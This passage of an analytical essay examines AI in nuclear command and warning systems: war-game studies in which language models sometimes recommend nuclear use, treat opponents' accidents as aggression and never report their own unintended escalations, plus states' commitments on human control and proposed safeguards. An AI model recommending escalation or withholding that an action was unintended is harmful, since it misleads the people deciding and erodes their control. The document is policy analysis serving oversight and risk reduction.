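Jensen and colleagues also tested whether a model would repeat its advice. A model gave the same answer in all five runs on only 43 per cent of crisis prompts, and on 24 per cent it recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. A model that gave its usual answer 85 per cent of the time would produce five matching answers on about 44 per cent of prompts. An officer who asked once would therefore usually get the model's typical advice, but could not tell whether that answer was an exception.

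Some of this variation arose because the researchers left some randomness in the models' choice of words and shuffled the order of the options each time. More consistent models were not necessarily more cautious. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview was the most consistent model in the crisis scenarios, but it also recommended nuclear use most often, though in only 1.9 per cent of answers.

The advice also depended on which state the model was advising. Averaged across models, nuclear threats or use made up 31 per cent of recommendations for North Korea and 10 per cent for the United States. The experiment cannot show whether this variation reflects bias or real differences in strategy, such as China's policy of not using nuclear weapons first. A quarter of the responses for China that the researchers reviewed in detail cited that policy.

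The multiple-choice format hid some of what the models would have proposed. When the researchers repeated a sample of the crisis prompts with "none of the above" as an option, models chose it in 12 of 64 answers. In those answers, they usually combined or qualified the listed actions, for example by proposing diplomacy backed by pressure. The study also had no human answers for comparison, and experts might disagree with one another as often as each model's own answers differed.

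Claude Sonnet 4.5 never recommended nuclear use in this test, but that does not show that its failure rate is very low. Answers to variations on one scenario are related, so Jensen and colleagues treated the scenario as the unit of analysis. If the 76 crisis scenarios count as independent trials, the 3/*n* rule gives an upper bound of about 4 per cent on the share of similar scenarios in which the model would recommend nuclear use.

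### From war games to analysts' desks

These experiments give nuclear organisations some reason to prefer equipment whose behaviour they can calculate. Changing the language of a model's reasoning changed its recommendations about nuclear weapons, which should not happen, and engineers could not have predicted the size of the effect from the model's parameters. But most of the games tested models as decision-makers, whereas a model assisting an analyst would more often summarise reports or estimate what an adversary might do.

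The forecasts in Payne's games are closer to that work than the launches are. Claude's forecasts were within 50 points of the opponent's actual move 66 per cent of the time, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.2 and 51 per cent for Gemini. The large underestimates were more worrying. In 6 to 11 per cent of forecasts, depending on the model, the opponent's move was at least 200 points higher than predicted, a gap that could separate a conventional attack from a nuclear demonstration.

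At least one accident occurred in 18 of the 21 games, and no model told its opponent that an escalation had been unintended. In the examples Payne gives, models also treated an opponent's accident as evidence of aggressive intent. An analyst's aid that did the same might describe a technical fault as a deliberate provocation. Whether this would happen with real intelligence reports is unknown, because the models had no sensor data or human sources to consult.

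The tabletop players' distrust may not last once people use a tool every day, so it is uncertain protection against such errors. If a tool made one serious mistake in 1,000 assessments and an officer saw 20 assessments per shift, the officer would encounter a mistake about once in 50 shifts. After several weeks without one, the officer might stop checking carefully, which is what Scharre fears will happen in peacetime. Wehsener and colleagues expect that today's distrust of AI may eventually fade, and they hope that familiarity will lead to informed use, but it could equally lead to automation bias.

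An experiment that could distinguish these outcomes would have to last for months. Researchers would insert a few known errors into realistic reports, have working analysts use a tool on them, and count the wrong answers the analysts accepted and the right ones they rejected. They could then repeat the test with unfamiliar reports and a sudden deadline to see whether the habits the analysts had formed in quiet weeks still worked.

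## What nuclear-armed states use and what they have promised

Outsiders cannot tell how many analysts and warning officers already use AI tools on nuclear questions. The public evidence comes in four grades. Official statements show what a government wants others to believe, which may differ from what it does. Budget and contract records show that somebody is paying for software, but not that officers use it. Expert reports may draw on people with inside knowledge, but readers cannot question those people. Where other evidence is missing, analysts infer what a government would probably do. For most of the nine nuclear-armed states, such inference is the only public evidence about AI inside nuclear command.

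### The United States

In testimony to a Senate subcommittee in March 2025, which Shanahan quotes, General Anthony Cotton said US Strategic Command would use AI and machine learning "to enable and accelerate decision-making". Cotton, who headed the command until December 2025, added that AI would remain subordinate to human authority and accountability.

Cotton named machine learning, so his testimony covered more than old rule-based software. But he did not specify which decisions he meant, and Strategic Command makes many, from when to service a bomber to what to advise the president during an attack. He also promised that people would decide, but not that they would have more time to do so. His testimony does not bind his successor, Admiral Richard Correll.

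A little written guidance existed by then. In October 2024, President Biden's White House issued a framework for AI in national security. Its prohibited uses included removing the human "in the loop" from actions critical to informing or carrying out a president's decision to start or stop using nuclear weapons. The Pentagon had made a similar commitment in its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review. A later president can withdraw either policy without Congress's approval.

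Four months after the framework appeared, thirty specialists, some of them from the executive branch and Congress, met for an unclassified workshop in Washington. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence, and Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* (2025), they knew of no agreed American guidance or metrics for judging proposals to put AI into NC3. The framework ruled out one outcome but gave officials no way to decide, for example, whether a model that filters radar data was good enough to install. The participants also wanted officials to compare AI with other ways of giving the president more time, such as a change in doctrine.

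In April 2025 the Congressional Budget Office estimated that modernising US nuclear command, communications and early-warning systems would cost $79 billion over ten years. The projects include new warning satellites and a new airborne command post, for which the Air Force awarded a $13 billion contract in 2024. The estimate does not show how much of the money, if any, will pay for AI.

New equipment matters partly because the old equipment limits what anyone can install. The workshop participants thought much of the American system was not modern enough to run AI in operations, and they saw this as an opportunity to decide where AI belonged before engineers finalised the designs. More worryingly, it could also mean that modernisation will remove a barrier to AI that nobody put there for safety reasons.

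Paul Scharre and his co-author Michael Depp told War on the Rocks in 2026 that they thought AI in nuclear operations was "clearly taking a back seat" at the Pentagon, which was concentrating on planning, intelligence analysis, operations and office work. They said work on nuclear uses of AI had not stopped, for example in NC3 cybersecurity. They also noted that the Pentagon had used AI for intelligence analysis and planning in the war with Iran.

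Isabelle Williams, a senior director at the Nuclear Threat Initiative, is more alarmed in *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical*, published in September 2026. She writes that AI is already moving into uses across the nuclear enterprise, including intelligence analysis, targeting and decision support. Her evidence for these uses comes from conventional wars in Ukraine and Iran, and she does not name a nuclear system that contains a learned model. This is good evidence of indirect integration, in which AI shapes what nuclear decision-makers learn from elsewhere, but weak evidence of direct integration.

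Williams and Scharre may therefore disagree less than their tones suggest. The Pentagon can give nuclear AI a low priority and still have AI influence nuclear decisions more every year, because the intelligence staffs and planners who have priority for AI also inform those decisions.

### Is AI already in the American warning system?

In September 2025 Shanahan saw no evidence that any nuclear-armed state intended to put AI directly into its NC3 systems or formal decision procedures. In February 2025 the workshop participants had broadly agreed that AI was already in parts of both, mainly in early warning and signals processing.

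Most of the conflict comes from the definition of AI. The workshop defined AI broadly as any computer system that does tasks which have traditionally required human intelligence. This includes rule-based software, which its report calls "classic AI". The report's example of classic AI in use is software that combines data from several command centres for early warning. According to the report, the United States is probably exploring machine learning for such tasks, and it is unclear whether anyone is considering generative AI, which produces text or images. Agahi avoids the term AI and calls the existing warning systems semi-automated.

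That definition of AI also covers the computers that raised the false alarms of 1979 and 1980. Shanahan, who once ran Project Maven, presumably meant learned models. His article is about opaque models, language models and software agents, none of which resemble a program that applies a fixed heat threshold.

Definitions do not explain everything, however. Cotton's testimony about machine learning, which appears in Shanahan's own article, is some evidence of an intention to use learned models close to nuclear decisions. Northrop Grumman's work on software to reduce false missile tracks suggests that somebody wanted a learned model for warning data. The cybersecurity AI that Scharre and Depp mention is inside NC3, although detecting intruders is very different from reporting an attack. Shanahan's claim is strongest if "formal decision procedures" means the steps by which officers declare an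 attack and the president orders a response. He also expected AI to enter NC3 systems within a decade.

| Claim about the United States | Best evidence | How firm it is |
|---|---|---|
| Rule-based software processes warning data | Government records of past false alarms; expert report | Firm |
| Developers are building learned models for warning data | Expert report of a company's work | Fairly firm |
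| AI is entering NC3 cybersecurity | Expert report | Fairly firm, with no details |
| Officers rely on a learned model to declare an attack | None in public | Unsupported |

The workshop report counts early warning among the "low-stakes" uses of AI. That label might be reasonable for classic software that merges data streams and has been used for decades, but it is strange for early warning as a whole, because a mistake there could convince a president that missiles were on their way.

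### Russia and China

Russia's best-known automated system is Perimeter, the semi-automated Soviet arrangement for retaliation. The evidence on how it works today comes from outside experts. President Putin has also announced Poseidon, a nuclear-armed, nuclear-powered torpedo that could cross an ocean, and said in October 2025 that Russia had tested it. Poseidon presumably has to steer itself for long periods, because seawater blocks most radio signals. Rule-based software can handle that navigation, so the need for it does not show that a learned model would choose the target or when to attack.

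The evidence on China's warning system is better than the evidence on its AI. The Pentagon's 2025 report on Chinese military power describes infrared satellites that could detect an intercontinental missile within about 90 seconds and alert a command centre a few minutes later. The Pentagon also believes that China is preparing to launch on warning. If so, Chinese officers will face the same short deadlines as American ones, with less experience of false alarms on their new satellites. They would have a reason to want software that sorts the data faster, but no public record shows what they have installed.

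VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* quotes Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, who says China's armed forces have sought to use AI to decide and act faster than an adversary. His reading is of Chinese military thinking in general, and the commanders of China's nuclear missiles, who work under much tighter political control, may not accept the same tools.

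Adversaries have to plan without knowing any of this. Participants in the 2025 workshop worried that states would assume the worst, for example that a rival had set its warning sensors to trigger a launch automatically. Shanahan also thinks the mere belief that a rival is bringing AI into nuclear command could be destabilising. A government that has no such system can therefore cause some of the danger by not saying so.

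### Britain and France

Britain made its main commitment in its 2022 defence AI strategy, where it promised to keep human political control of its nuclear weapons at all times, regardless of how it uses AI in its strategic systems. This commitment allows AI in those systems and rules out only the loss of political control. The strategy does not list any current uses.

France set up a defence AI agency in 2024, which is evidence of AI use across its armed forces but not in its nuclear force. Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) notes that in March 2026 President Macron disclosed plans to enlarge the French arsenal. A larger force needs more planning and maintenance, and AI might help with both, but no public evidence connects the planned enlargement to the creation of the AI agency.

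Both countries rely mainly on submarines, which can retaliate after an attack, so they have less reason to speed up their warning than a state with vulnerable silos does. This is probably the best reason to expect them to be cautious, and a better one than their silence.

### India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea

India's published doctrine allows only the civilian political leadership to authorise nuclear retaliation, but it dates from 2003, long before the present concern about AI. The Indian and Pakistani armed forces have both announced AI projects for conventional uses, but neither government has described any AI in its nuclear command. Perry World House describes the two countries' brief conflict in May 2025 as escalating quickly to Indian air strikes deep inside Pakistan. In such a conflict, their leaders could need answers fast.

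Israel does not confirm that it has nuclear weapons, so it has no public policy on the software that might support them. Press reports of Israeli AI tools that select targets in Gaza show that its forces can build and use decision-support software at scale, but any claim that Israel has similar software for nuclear decisions would be a guess.

A law North Korea adopted in September 2022 provides for a nuclear strike "automatically and immediately" if an attack endangers the command system over its nuclear forces. "Automatically" suggests that a machine would launch the strike, but it could equally mean that officers have standing orders to fire if they lose contact with the leadership. Outsiders do not know which is meant, or whether North Korea has made any technical preparation. Kim Jong Un has called for more AI in the country's drones, but that statement concerned conventional weapons.

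| State | AI in nuclear command | Grade of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Russia | Semi-automated retaliation system; no confirmed learned model | Expert report |
| China | Faster warning satellites; software unknown | US government report for the satellites, inference for AI |
| Britain | Government has left room for AI in strategic systems | Official statement, with no uses listed |
| France | Nothing public | Inference |
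| India and Pakistan | Nothing public | Inference |
| Israel | Nothing public | Inference |
| North Korea | Law provides for "automatic" retaliation; means unknown | Official text for the law, inference for AI |

### Promises before 2026

France, Britain and the United States made the widest promise in a working paper they submitted to the United Nations in 2022. Shanahan quotes it as a commitment to "human control and involvement for all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions" on using nuclear weapons. The word "informing" extends the promise beyond the launch decision to at least some of the information behind it. The paper does not mention AI, which is an advantage because the promise applies to any machine, and nobody can avoid it by arguing that a program is too simple to count as AI.

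The words "critical" and "control" are less helpful because the three governments did not define them. An officer who glances at a model's assessment before passing it on is involved, but it is unclear whether that officer has control, particularly if there was no time to check the assessment.

In February 2023 the US State Department published a declaration on the responsible use of military AI, recommending the same kind of human control to other governments as a best practice. It dropped this language from the revised version that November. Shanahan notes that the final text does not mention nuclear weapons. Countries that endorsed it therefore made no promise about nuclear command.

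China joined a narrower commitment in November 2024. According to the White House's account of their meeting, President Biden and President Xi affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. They did not mention how officers would carry out that decision or what would inform it. Writers often describe the commitment more broadly. Shanahan describes an agreement that AI must not replace human judgement in authorising or carrying out launches, and Scharre and Depp write that humans must keep control of nuclear weapons.

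It was still the first such commitment from China, and Scharre and Depp call it a valuable first step. With it, all of the five states that the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises as nuclear powers except Russia had endorsed human control in some form.

In the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2025, which became law in December 2024, Congress declared that the use of AI should not compromise the integrity of nuclear safeguards. It named the functioning of weapons, the validation of messages from command authorities, and the principle that people must take positive action to carry out a president's decision. The provision mainly covers the steps after a decision and does little to address the warning and advice that come before it. Congress did not set a required error rate or name an official who must certify that a system complies.

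Pravda.Ru's *Russia, China, and US Discuss Human Control Over Nuclear AI* reports that a year later, in December 2025, the UN General Assembly adopted Resolution 80/23, which called for exclusive human control over nuclear command systems. It says that no nuclear-armed state supported the resolution, and that those states objected that its language was vague and could restrict military development. It also claims that the resolution "prohibits" AI from starting a strike by itself, but the General Assembly can only recommend such a rule, not impose it. A Russian news site is not an ideal source for a UN vote, but if the report is right, four states that had endorsed human control in their own statements declined to endorse a text on it drafted by others.

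### Talks in late 2026

By 2026, other nuclear agreements were failing and gave these promises little support. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic nuclear forces, expired in February without a successor, and that year's review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty ended without an agreed document.

Officials from the five recognised nuclear powers met privately in New York in the week of 5 October. The Arms Control Association's *Nuclear-Weapon States Consult as Trump Talks Denuclearization* (2026) reports that the meeting was one of a series of informal talks that began in 2010, and that no government had disclosed what they discussed. Pravda.Ru cites the association as reporting that these consultations cover AI. They may well, but AI is not among the agenda items that the association quotes from France, which chaired the series. Those items include nuclear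 testing and the production of material for weapons.

The United States and China opened a separate dialogue on AI after Xi's visit to the White House in September. Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) reported a speech in which Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two governments were setting up a direct channel to warn each other of serious AI incidents. He also expected them to compare ways of testing advanced models before release. The channel could help in a nuclear crisis if a faulty program made one side's forces behave strangely. But Bessent did not say whether it would cover military systems, and an adversary might not believe that a fault was to blame.

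Trump, Xi and Putin then met in Shenzhen, China, on 19 November. Pravda.Ru, citing the South China Morning Post, reported that their governments were seeking an agreement on human control over the use of nuclear weapons. The leaders' joint declaration, which Croucher (2026) goes through line by line in *Trump, Xi, and Putin's warless peace declaration*, contains no such commitment. The leaders reaffirmed that nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought, and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks without setting a date, venue or agenda. According to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026), Putin acknowledged that the declaration set no ambitious goals and that nobody would be forced to comply.

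Daryl Kimball, who heads the Arms Control Association, was unimpressed. In the association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026), he points out that all five recognised nuclear powers made the same statement about nuclear war in January 2022 and went further on disarmament. (That statement is separate from the three-power working paper of the same year.) His criticism is fair on disarmament, but the promised dialogue has one advantage for AI because Russia would take part.

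The day after the summit, Bessent announced a further result, from Trump's talks with Xi alone. He told CNBC that both sides agreed "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. The understanding is broader than the 2024 statement because it covers conventional operations, but weaker because Bessent did not mention nuclear weapons and a person can be involved in a decision without controlling it. He also described the rule's scope inconsistently, applying it at one point to any military decision that AI makes and at another only to major actions.

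VOA found that no written statement from the talks mentioned the agreement, so the public has only Bessent's account. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how the agreement would work or how anyone would monitor it.

### What each promise would forbid

Four hypothetical cases show how the commitments differ. The governments have not agreed on what human control requires in practice, so the answers are based on the published or reported wording of the commitments.

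| Case | 2022 French, British and US paper | 2024 US–China statement | US law for fiscal 2025 | 2026 Trump–Xi understanding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A machine decides to launch nuclear weapons | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| A president decides, then software checks the order and fires with no further human action | Forbidden | Probably allowed | Forbidden | Probably allowed |
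| A model declares an attack with no officer reviewing it, and a president decides what to do | Probably forbidden | Allowed | Not clearly covered | Probably allowed |
| An analyst passes on a language model's mistaken summary, which raises the threat estimate | Unclear | Allowed | Not clearly covered | Allowed |

"Forbidden" here means contrary to the commitment. The 2022 paper and the two understandings with China are political promises, so a government that broke them would face embarrassment but no legal penalty.

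All four commitments cover the first case, which no state is known to want. The commitments agree less on the later cases in the table, where AI is more likely to be in use. The third case depends on whether declaring an attack counts as an action "critical to informing" a president, and it is hard to see what would count if that does not. The fourth case is harder to judge, because the summary might be one of hundreds that day and nobody would have known beforehand that it was critical.

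A government could therefore keep its promise to China while a president with seven minutes to decide relied entirely on a model's assessment of the situation. The Arms Control Association's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) calls for agreements that turn the broad principle of human control into operational safeguards. For the third case, one such safeguard might require an officer to see the sensor data as well as the model's conclusion before briefing the president.

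Other states would struggle to check whether anyone followed such a rule. Inspectors can count missiles and satellites can photograph silos, but satellite images of a warning centre can't show whether its officers question the software's output or simply repeat it.

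## The argument that entanglement is hard to avoid

If other states cannot check how a warning centre uses its software, none of them can be sure that a rival is holding back on AI. This is one of several reasons for thinking that nuclear decisions will come to depend on AI whether or not governments want them to. Most writers give only some of the reasons. Together they make an argument with five premises:

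1. AI will spread through conventional intelligence and command.
2. Nuclear decisions draw on conventional intelligence and command.
3. The volume of data and the short time for decisions make it costly to do without AI.
4. Each nuclear-armed state fears that its rivals will gain from AI.
5. Nobody can draw a clean boundary between nuclear and other uses of AI, or verify that a rival respects one.

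On this argument, a preference for hard-wired equipment protects the equipment but not the judgement that people form from outside information. A government could keep every learned model out of its warning computers and still have a leader who expected an attack because of information from a model used elsewhere.

### AI will spread through conventional forces

Angry Planet interviewed about a dozen nuclear experts in Chicago in July 2025. They warned that mixing AI and nuclear weapons was inevitable and had probably begun. PC Gamer, summarising a report in Wired, quotes Robert Latiff, a retired US Air Force major general, who thinks AI is "like electricity" and will get into everything. In her article for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, Williams gives the more specific reason that commercial firms are driving AI forward largely outside governments' direct control.

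The comparison with electricity also supports a more hopeful view, that people can limit what a technology reaches even when it is almost everywhere. Every nuclear weapon contains electrical circuits, yet engineers use purpose-built barriers to keep stray current away from the detonators.

Armed forces may also adopt AI more slowly than these experts expect. Horowitz reports that the difficulty of validating AI in critical systems is a major obstacle to the American military adopting it. He adds that early accidents can turn a bureaucracy against a whole technology, which arguably helped cause the "AI winters" of past decades, when investment fell sharply. The Air Force kept using its floppy disks until 2019. Scharre and Depp think nuclear uses of AI are a low priority at the Pentagon.

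But these delays mostly affect equipment inside NC3, and the premise is about everything outside it. The Pentagon wants more than $1.5 billion in a single year to give more people access to Maven. An accident could reverse this trend only if it discredited the use of AI to summarise reports and search photographs as well as to control weapons.

### Nuclear decisions draw on conventional intelligence

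Shanahan and Kimball both hold this premise, and some states have written it into their nuclear doctrines. *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus* (Su, Wan and colleagues, 2025), a report for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, reviews the official texts. Russia's doctrine, revised in November 2024, requires leaders to judge how serious a conventional threat is and what damage it could do to important state or military sites. The American nuclear review of 2018 allowed for a nuclear response to "significant non-nuclear strategic attacks". American regional commands, which also run conventional wars, help to nominate and vet targets for nuclear weapons. Missile-warning satellites cannot provide the information needed for any of these decisions.

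Kimball (2026), in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*, worries about the options that leaders see as well as the facts. Commanders under pressure might receive an algorithm's list of responses that leaves out the more creative ones. According to Lin, an AI with authority to attack satellites that help conventional weapons find their targets could cause the kind of misunderstanding that Acton describes, even if no AI gave advice or was used in nuclear command.

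Officers could try to break the connection by judging a warning only from their own sensors. That would stop a mistaken summary of a satellite photograph from influencing them, but they would also lose some of their reasons for doubting an alarm. In 1983 Petrov doubted his computer mainly because he expected a real American attack to be much larger, a belief that did not come from his sensors. The president would still need outside information to decide how to respond.

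### Doing without AI is costly

Su and colleagues give an extreme example of time pressure. In the May 2025 conflict, India fired BrahMos cruise missiles with AI-based guidance, and one strike hit an air base near Pakistan's nuclear command centres. An adviser to Pakistan's prime minister later said that Pakistan had only 30 to 45 seconds to assess whether the incoming missile carried a nuclear warhead. Su and colleagues see this as a strong incentive for Pakistan to use AI to respond faster.

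The example is better evidence that Pakistan is under pressure than that AI could relieve it. A radar can measure a missile's speed and path but cannot detect what is inside it, and software cannot recover information that no sensor recorded. Pakistan would gain more by deciding to wait until a warhead had exploded, although its leaders might reject that if they feared dying in the first explosion. They might also buy the software hoping to save a few seconds on other steps.

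States can also shorten their response times without learned models. China and, according to some analysts, India are improving their ability to launch on warning. Su and colleagues note that nobody has yet directly linked AI to these efforts, which involve radars, satellites and missiles kept ready with their warheads attached.

An agency could limit the data it collects to what its analysts can read. This might be sensible, but few officials would want to defend it after a surprise attack if an unread photograph turned out to show the preparations. One drawback of doing without AI is therefore the risk of blame, which exists whether or not the model would have found the photograph.

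### Fear of falling behind

Su and colleagues argue that fear of being left behind could push a state to put more AI into its nuclear forces. They cite work from Tsinghua University in Beijing reporting that China and Russia increasingly worry about American technology for tracking mobile launchers.

One can object that a rival gains no advantage from a warning model that raises false alarms, and that copying it would only create a second source of them. A state may also respond to a rival's AI with something other than AI. According to Su and colleagues, Pakistan has worked on missiles that carry several warheads, partly because India's missile defences use AI. A 2024 report from Lawrence Livermore, an American weapons laboratory, proposed land-based missiles on mobile launchers because AI and better sensors might expose American submarines. Neither response puts a learned model into nuclear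 command, though both could make an arms race worse.

Fear could still keep two governments from restraint even if both wanted it. Suppose each can either restrain its use of AI around nuclear forces or adopt AI freely, and each gives the outcomes for itself these invented scores.

| | Rival restrains | Rival adopts AI |
|---|---|---|
| This state restrains | 3 | 0 |
| This state adopts AI | 2 | 1 |

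Mutual restraint is the best outcome for both, but restraint by one side alone is the worst outcome for that side. If *q* is the probability that the rival restrains, restraint has an average score of 3*q*, while adoption has an average score of

2*q* + (1 − *q*) = *q* + 1.

Restraint is better only if *q* is greater than one half. Two governments with these preferences could both adopt AI only because neither trusted the other enough. But this result depends on the scores. If a model made a state's own warning worse, adopting it would be a mistake whatever the rival did. If leaders thought AI so useful that adopting it was better even when the rival held back, they would adopt it however much they trusted the rival.

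### Horowitz's second-strike argument

Horowitz thinks the pressure to take risks with AI depends mainly on second-strike capability. A state that fears losing its weapons or leaders in a first strike has more reason to accept an unreliable system in exchange for speed, while one that is sure it could retaliate can keep slower, better-understood systems. Horowitz therefore expects the United States to be cautious, and North Korea or even Pakistan to be more tempted by automation.

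In the game above, a secure second strike would raise the score for restraining alone, because a rival with AI still could not disarm the state. If that score rose from 0 to 0.8, restraint would average 3*q* + 0.8(1 − *q*) and be the better choice whenever *q* was greater than one in six. The state could then hold back even if it thought its rival probably would not.

Horowitz acknowledges that there is too little evidence to test his argument, and Russia doesn't fit it well. Russia has many submarines and mobile missiles, which should make it confident in its second strike, but it has announced the Poseidon torpedo, and Russian sources have discussed uncrewed bombers that would carry nuclear weapons. Horowitz suggests that Russia feels weaker than the United States in conventional war and might therefore rely on nuclear weapons earlier. This is plausible, but it makes the theory harder to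 disprove, because either a weak second strike or weak conventional forces can now explain an interest in automation.

A state's political system may also affect how much it relies on algorithms. Autocratic leaders often distrust their own soldiers, and Horowitz thinks they might welcome algorithms that reduce the number of people involved in a launch. An autocracy could then take the risks of automation even if well-hidden submarines secured its second strike and made those risks unnecessary.

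A state's confidence in its second strike can also decline, as the Livermore proposal shows. Horowitz's argument is limited to dangerous uses of AI in nuclear forces. A state that is entirely confident in its second strike could keep its old launch procedures and still use AI throughout its intelligence agencies.

### A boundary that nobody can check

Lin makes the best case for the fifth premise. Civilian needs drive most work on AI, and that work takes place indoors, where satellites cannot see it. Even inspectors could not tell what a computer was doing without seeing the code running on it, and a determined adversary could easily disguise the code's purpose. Lin concludes that any international agreement to limit AI in nuclear command would be "fundamentally unverifiable".

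This argument is persuasive about limits on software, but some useful agreements do not require inspecting it. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement, which set rules for encounters between their ships and aircraft. Each navy could see how the other behaved. A state can also draw a boundary for its own safety whether or not a rival does the same, just as American engineers made warheads safer without needing Soviet agreement.

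Drawing the boundary is harder. A rule can keep a learned model off a warning computer, but it cannot make an analyst forget a model's output from that morning. The fifth premise is therefore too pessimistic about equipment but mostly right about information.

### Is integration a bad thing?

In this argument, competition forces nuclear organisations to accept AI despite its drawbacks, but some specialists think they should want it. Mallory Stewart, the former assistant secretary of state, told Angry Planet that officials must reduce AI's risks and keep re-evaluating it, but that cutting it off entirely "is also a problem".

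Horowitz compares excessive distrust of AI with a mistake from the American Civil War. Union generals preferred familiar muzzle-loading rifles although better breech-loading and repeating rifles were available, and research suggests that the delay in adopting them hurt the army's performance. A warning organisation that rejected a good tool could similarly miss evidence that an alarm was false. But generals could test a new rifle in an afternoon, while a warning organisation might wait decades for an alarm serious enough to show whether its tool works. Horowitz still thinks slightly too much distrust could be useful in detecting missile attacks, because it guards against automation bias.

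### Influence, dependence and loss of control

People who call entanglement inevitable may mean that AI will have some influence on nuclear decisions, that states will come to depend on it dangerously, or that people will lose control of nuclear weapons. These conclusions need very different amounts of support.

If AI spreads through conventional forces and nuclear decisions draw on those forces, AI will almost certainly have some influence on nuclear decisions. The evidence for both conditions is good, at least in the United States. The conclusion is modest, because the influence may be small, harmless or helpful.

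Dependence on AI is dangerous when officers and leaders could not notice and correct an AI error in the time they have. The drawbacks of doing without AI and the fear of rivals make dangerous dependence more likely, but neither makes it certain, because governments can still change how much time leaders have and which checks they use. Nobody has measured how close any state is to dangerous dependence. The research organisation Rethink Priorities roughly estimated how much AI adds to the risk of war, but the estimate was a personal judgement and is now dated.

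The five premises do not imply that humans will lose control. Lin knows of no serious proposal to let a computer decide to launch nuclear weapons. Horowitz argues that leaders generally avoid limiting their own choices because they want to control escalation themselves. A leader who feared being killed in a first strike might make an exception, as the Soviet leadership may have done with Perimeter.

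Lin describes a case that is hard to classify. Software processes all the satellite and radar data without human help, then gives the national leader a recommendation with high confidence. The leader is formally in the loop but has no other information. This could happen without any government deciding to hand over control, because software could take over one officer's job at a time, each time for a good reason.

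### Lin's five principles

Lin starts from the fact that people can use AI anywhere they use computers, which in a nuclear organisation is everywhere. He offers five principles for deciding where it belongs:

- People remain the most important part of nuclear command.
- Officials should judge AI together with the rest of a country's nuclear posture, including its forces, doctrine and command arrangements.
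- States that fear a rival's AI are very unlikely to reach acceptable agreements to limit it.
- A state can still reduce the risks from its own AI by restraining itself.
- AI can sometimes strengthen human control over nuclear weapons.

The second principle matters because the same warning model is more dangerous in a country that plans to launch on warning than in one that does not. Lin points out that a state could reduce the danger from false warnings by giving up missiles in silos, though he does not say whether it should.

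To help with self-restraint, Lin lists six conditions that make a use of AI less risky: the stakes are low, there is time for review, there is a clear standard of truth, the model can be isolated, companies already use AI for something similar, and people could prevent the worst results of a failure. He thinks a use makes more sense the more of these conditions it meets, but he does not combine them into a score because they measure different things.

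This list is hard to apply because whether a tool meets the conditions can change overnight, as it does for software that filters warning data. A language model that summarises intelligence reports meets most of the conditions on a quiet day but far fewer in a crisis. Officials who approve the tool on a quiet day also approve it for a crisis, unless they set a separate rule for when to stop using it.

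Lin's main example of AI that strengthens control is its use in the programme that decides which Americans may work with nuclear weapons. The programme requires continuous checks for problems such as debt, drug use or security violations, which produce a lot of information. AI could flag cases for a person to review. It could also help guards recognise authorised staff, for example by the way they walk. If the software wrongly flags someone, a reviewer has time to discover the mistake.

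### What each safeguard would change

The following table matches seven proposed safeguards with the premise that each would weaken.

| Safeguard | Premise it would weaken | What it would leave in place |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping learned models out of defined functions | Nobody can draw a clean boundary | Information from outside the boundary |
| A moratorium on language models in NC3 | Nobody can draw a clean boundary | Language models in intelligence agencies |
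| Labels on assessments that AI has shaped | Nuclear decisions draw on conventional intelligence | The influence itself, though people could see it |
| Independent warning channels | Nuclear decisions draw on conventional intelligence | Shared estimates of the threat |
| Fail-safe reviews | Nobody can draw a clean boundary | Rivals' doubts |
| Longer decision times | Doing without AI is costly | The volume of data |
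| Confidence-building measures | Each state fears its rivals | Limits that nobody can verify |

None of them would stop AI from spreading through conventional forces. A slowdown in AI development might stop it, and *Humanity at the Threshold* (2026), a Global Nobel Laureates Assembly declaration adopted at the Vatican in July, calls for governments and companies to make a coordinated slowdown possible. But during a slowdown, armed forces would keep the models they already have, which are good enough to shape an analyst's view of a crisis.

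### Keeping models out of some functions

The same declaration calls for a treaty against the "reckless integration" of AI into nuclear command. This wording is weak because no government thinks its own plans are reckless. Nikita Gryazin of the European Leadership Network, a think tank, says the declaration's value will depend on whether governments turn its principles into rules (Clarke, 2026, *Nobel Laureates Call for Slowing AI, Nuclear Arms Races*).

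A more precise rule would name functions. For example, it might bar learned models from declaring an attack, selecting a nuclear target or sending a launch order. The main drawback would be losing any model that could have done one of these jobs better than the present system. The rule could also fail without anyone breaking it. If a model only ranked possible attacks, but officers always accepted the top one, the model would in effect be declaring attacks.

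Su and colleagues suggest starting with an international ban on autonomous nuclear weapon systems, since no state is thought to operate one. The ban might have to cover every vehicle that can carry either nuclear or conventional weapons, because a state could otherwise claim that its nuclear system was conventional. Navies and air forces that want uncrewed vehicles for conventional war would resist such a broad ban.

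Su and colleagues report that officials from states without nuclear weapons have objected in private to the principle of human control, fearing that it could make a human decision to use nuclear weapons seem legitimate.

Saltini, lead author of the guide to American NC3, has proposed a moratorium on language models in NC3. Little would probably be lost now, because there is no public evidence that warning officers rely on such models, and engineers would have time to find out how to test them. More would be lost if the models improved and the moratorium had no agreed end. Its main gap is that analysts outside NC3 could still use language models to write the reports that warning officers read. It would also allow other learned models, such as one that filters radar data.

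Kimball wants nuclear-armed states to discuss automated firebreaks, which would block AI actions that could lead to nuclear escalation. These firebreaks, like the human one that Klare and Liang propose, could stop a forbidden command but not a misleading summary.

### Labels and independent channels

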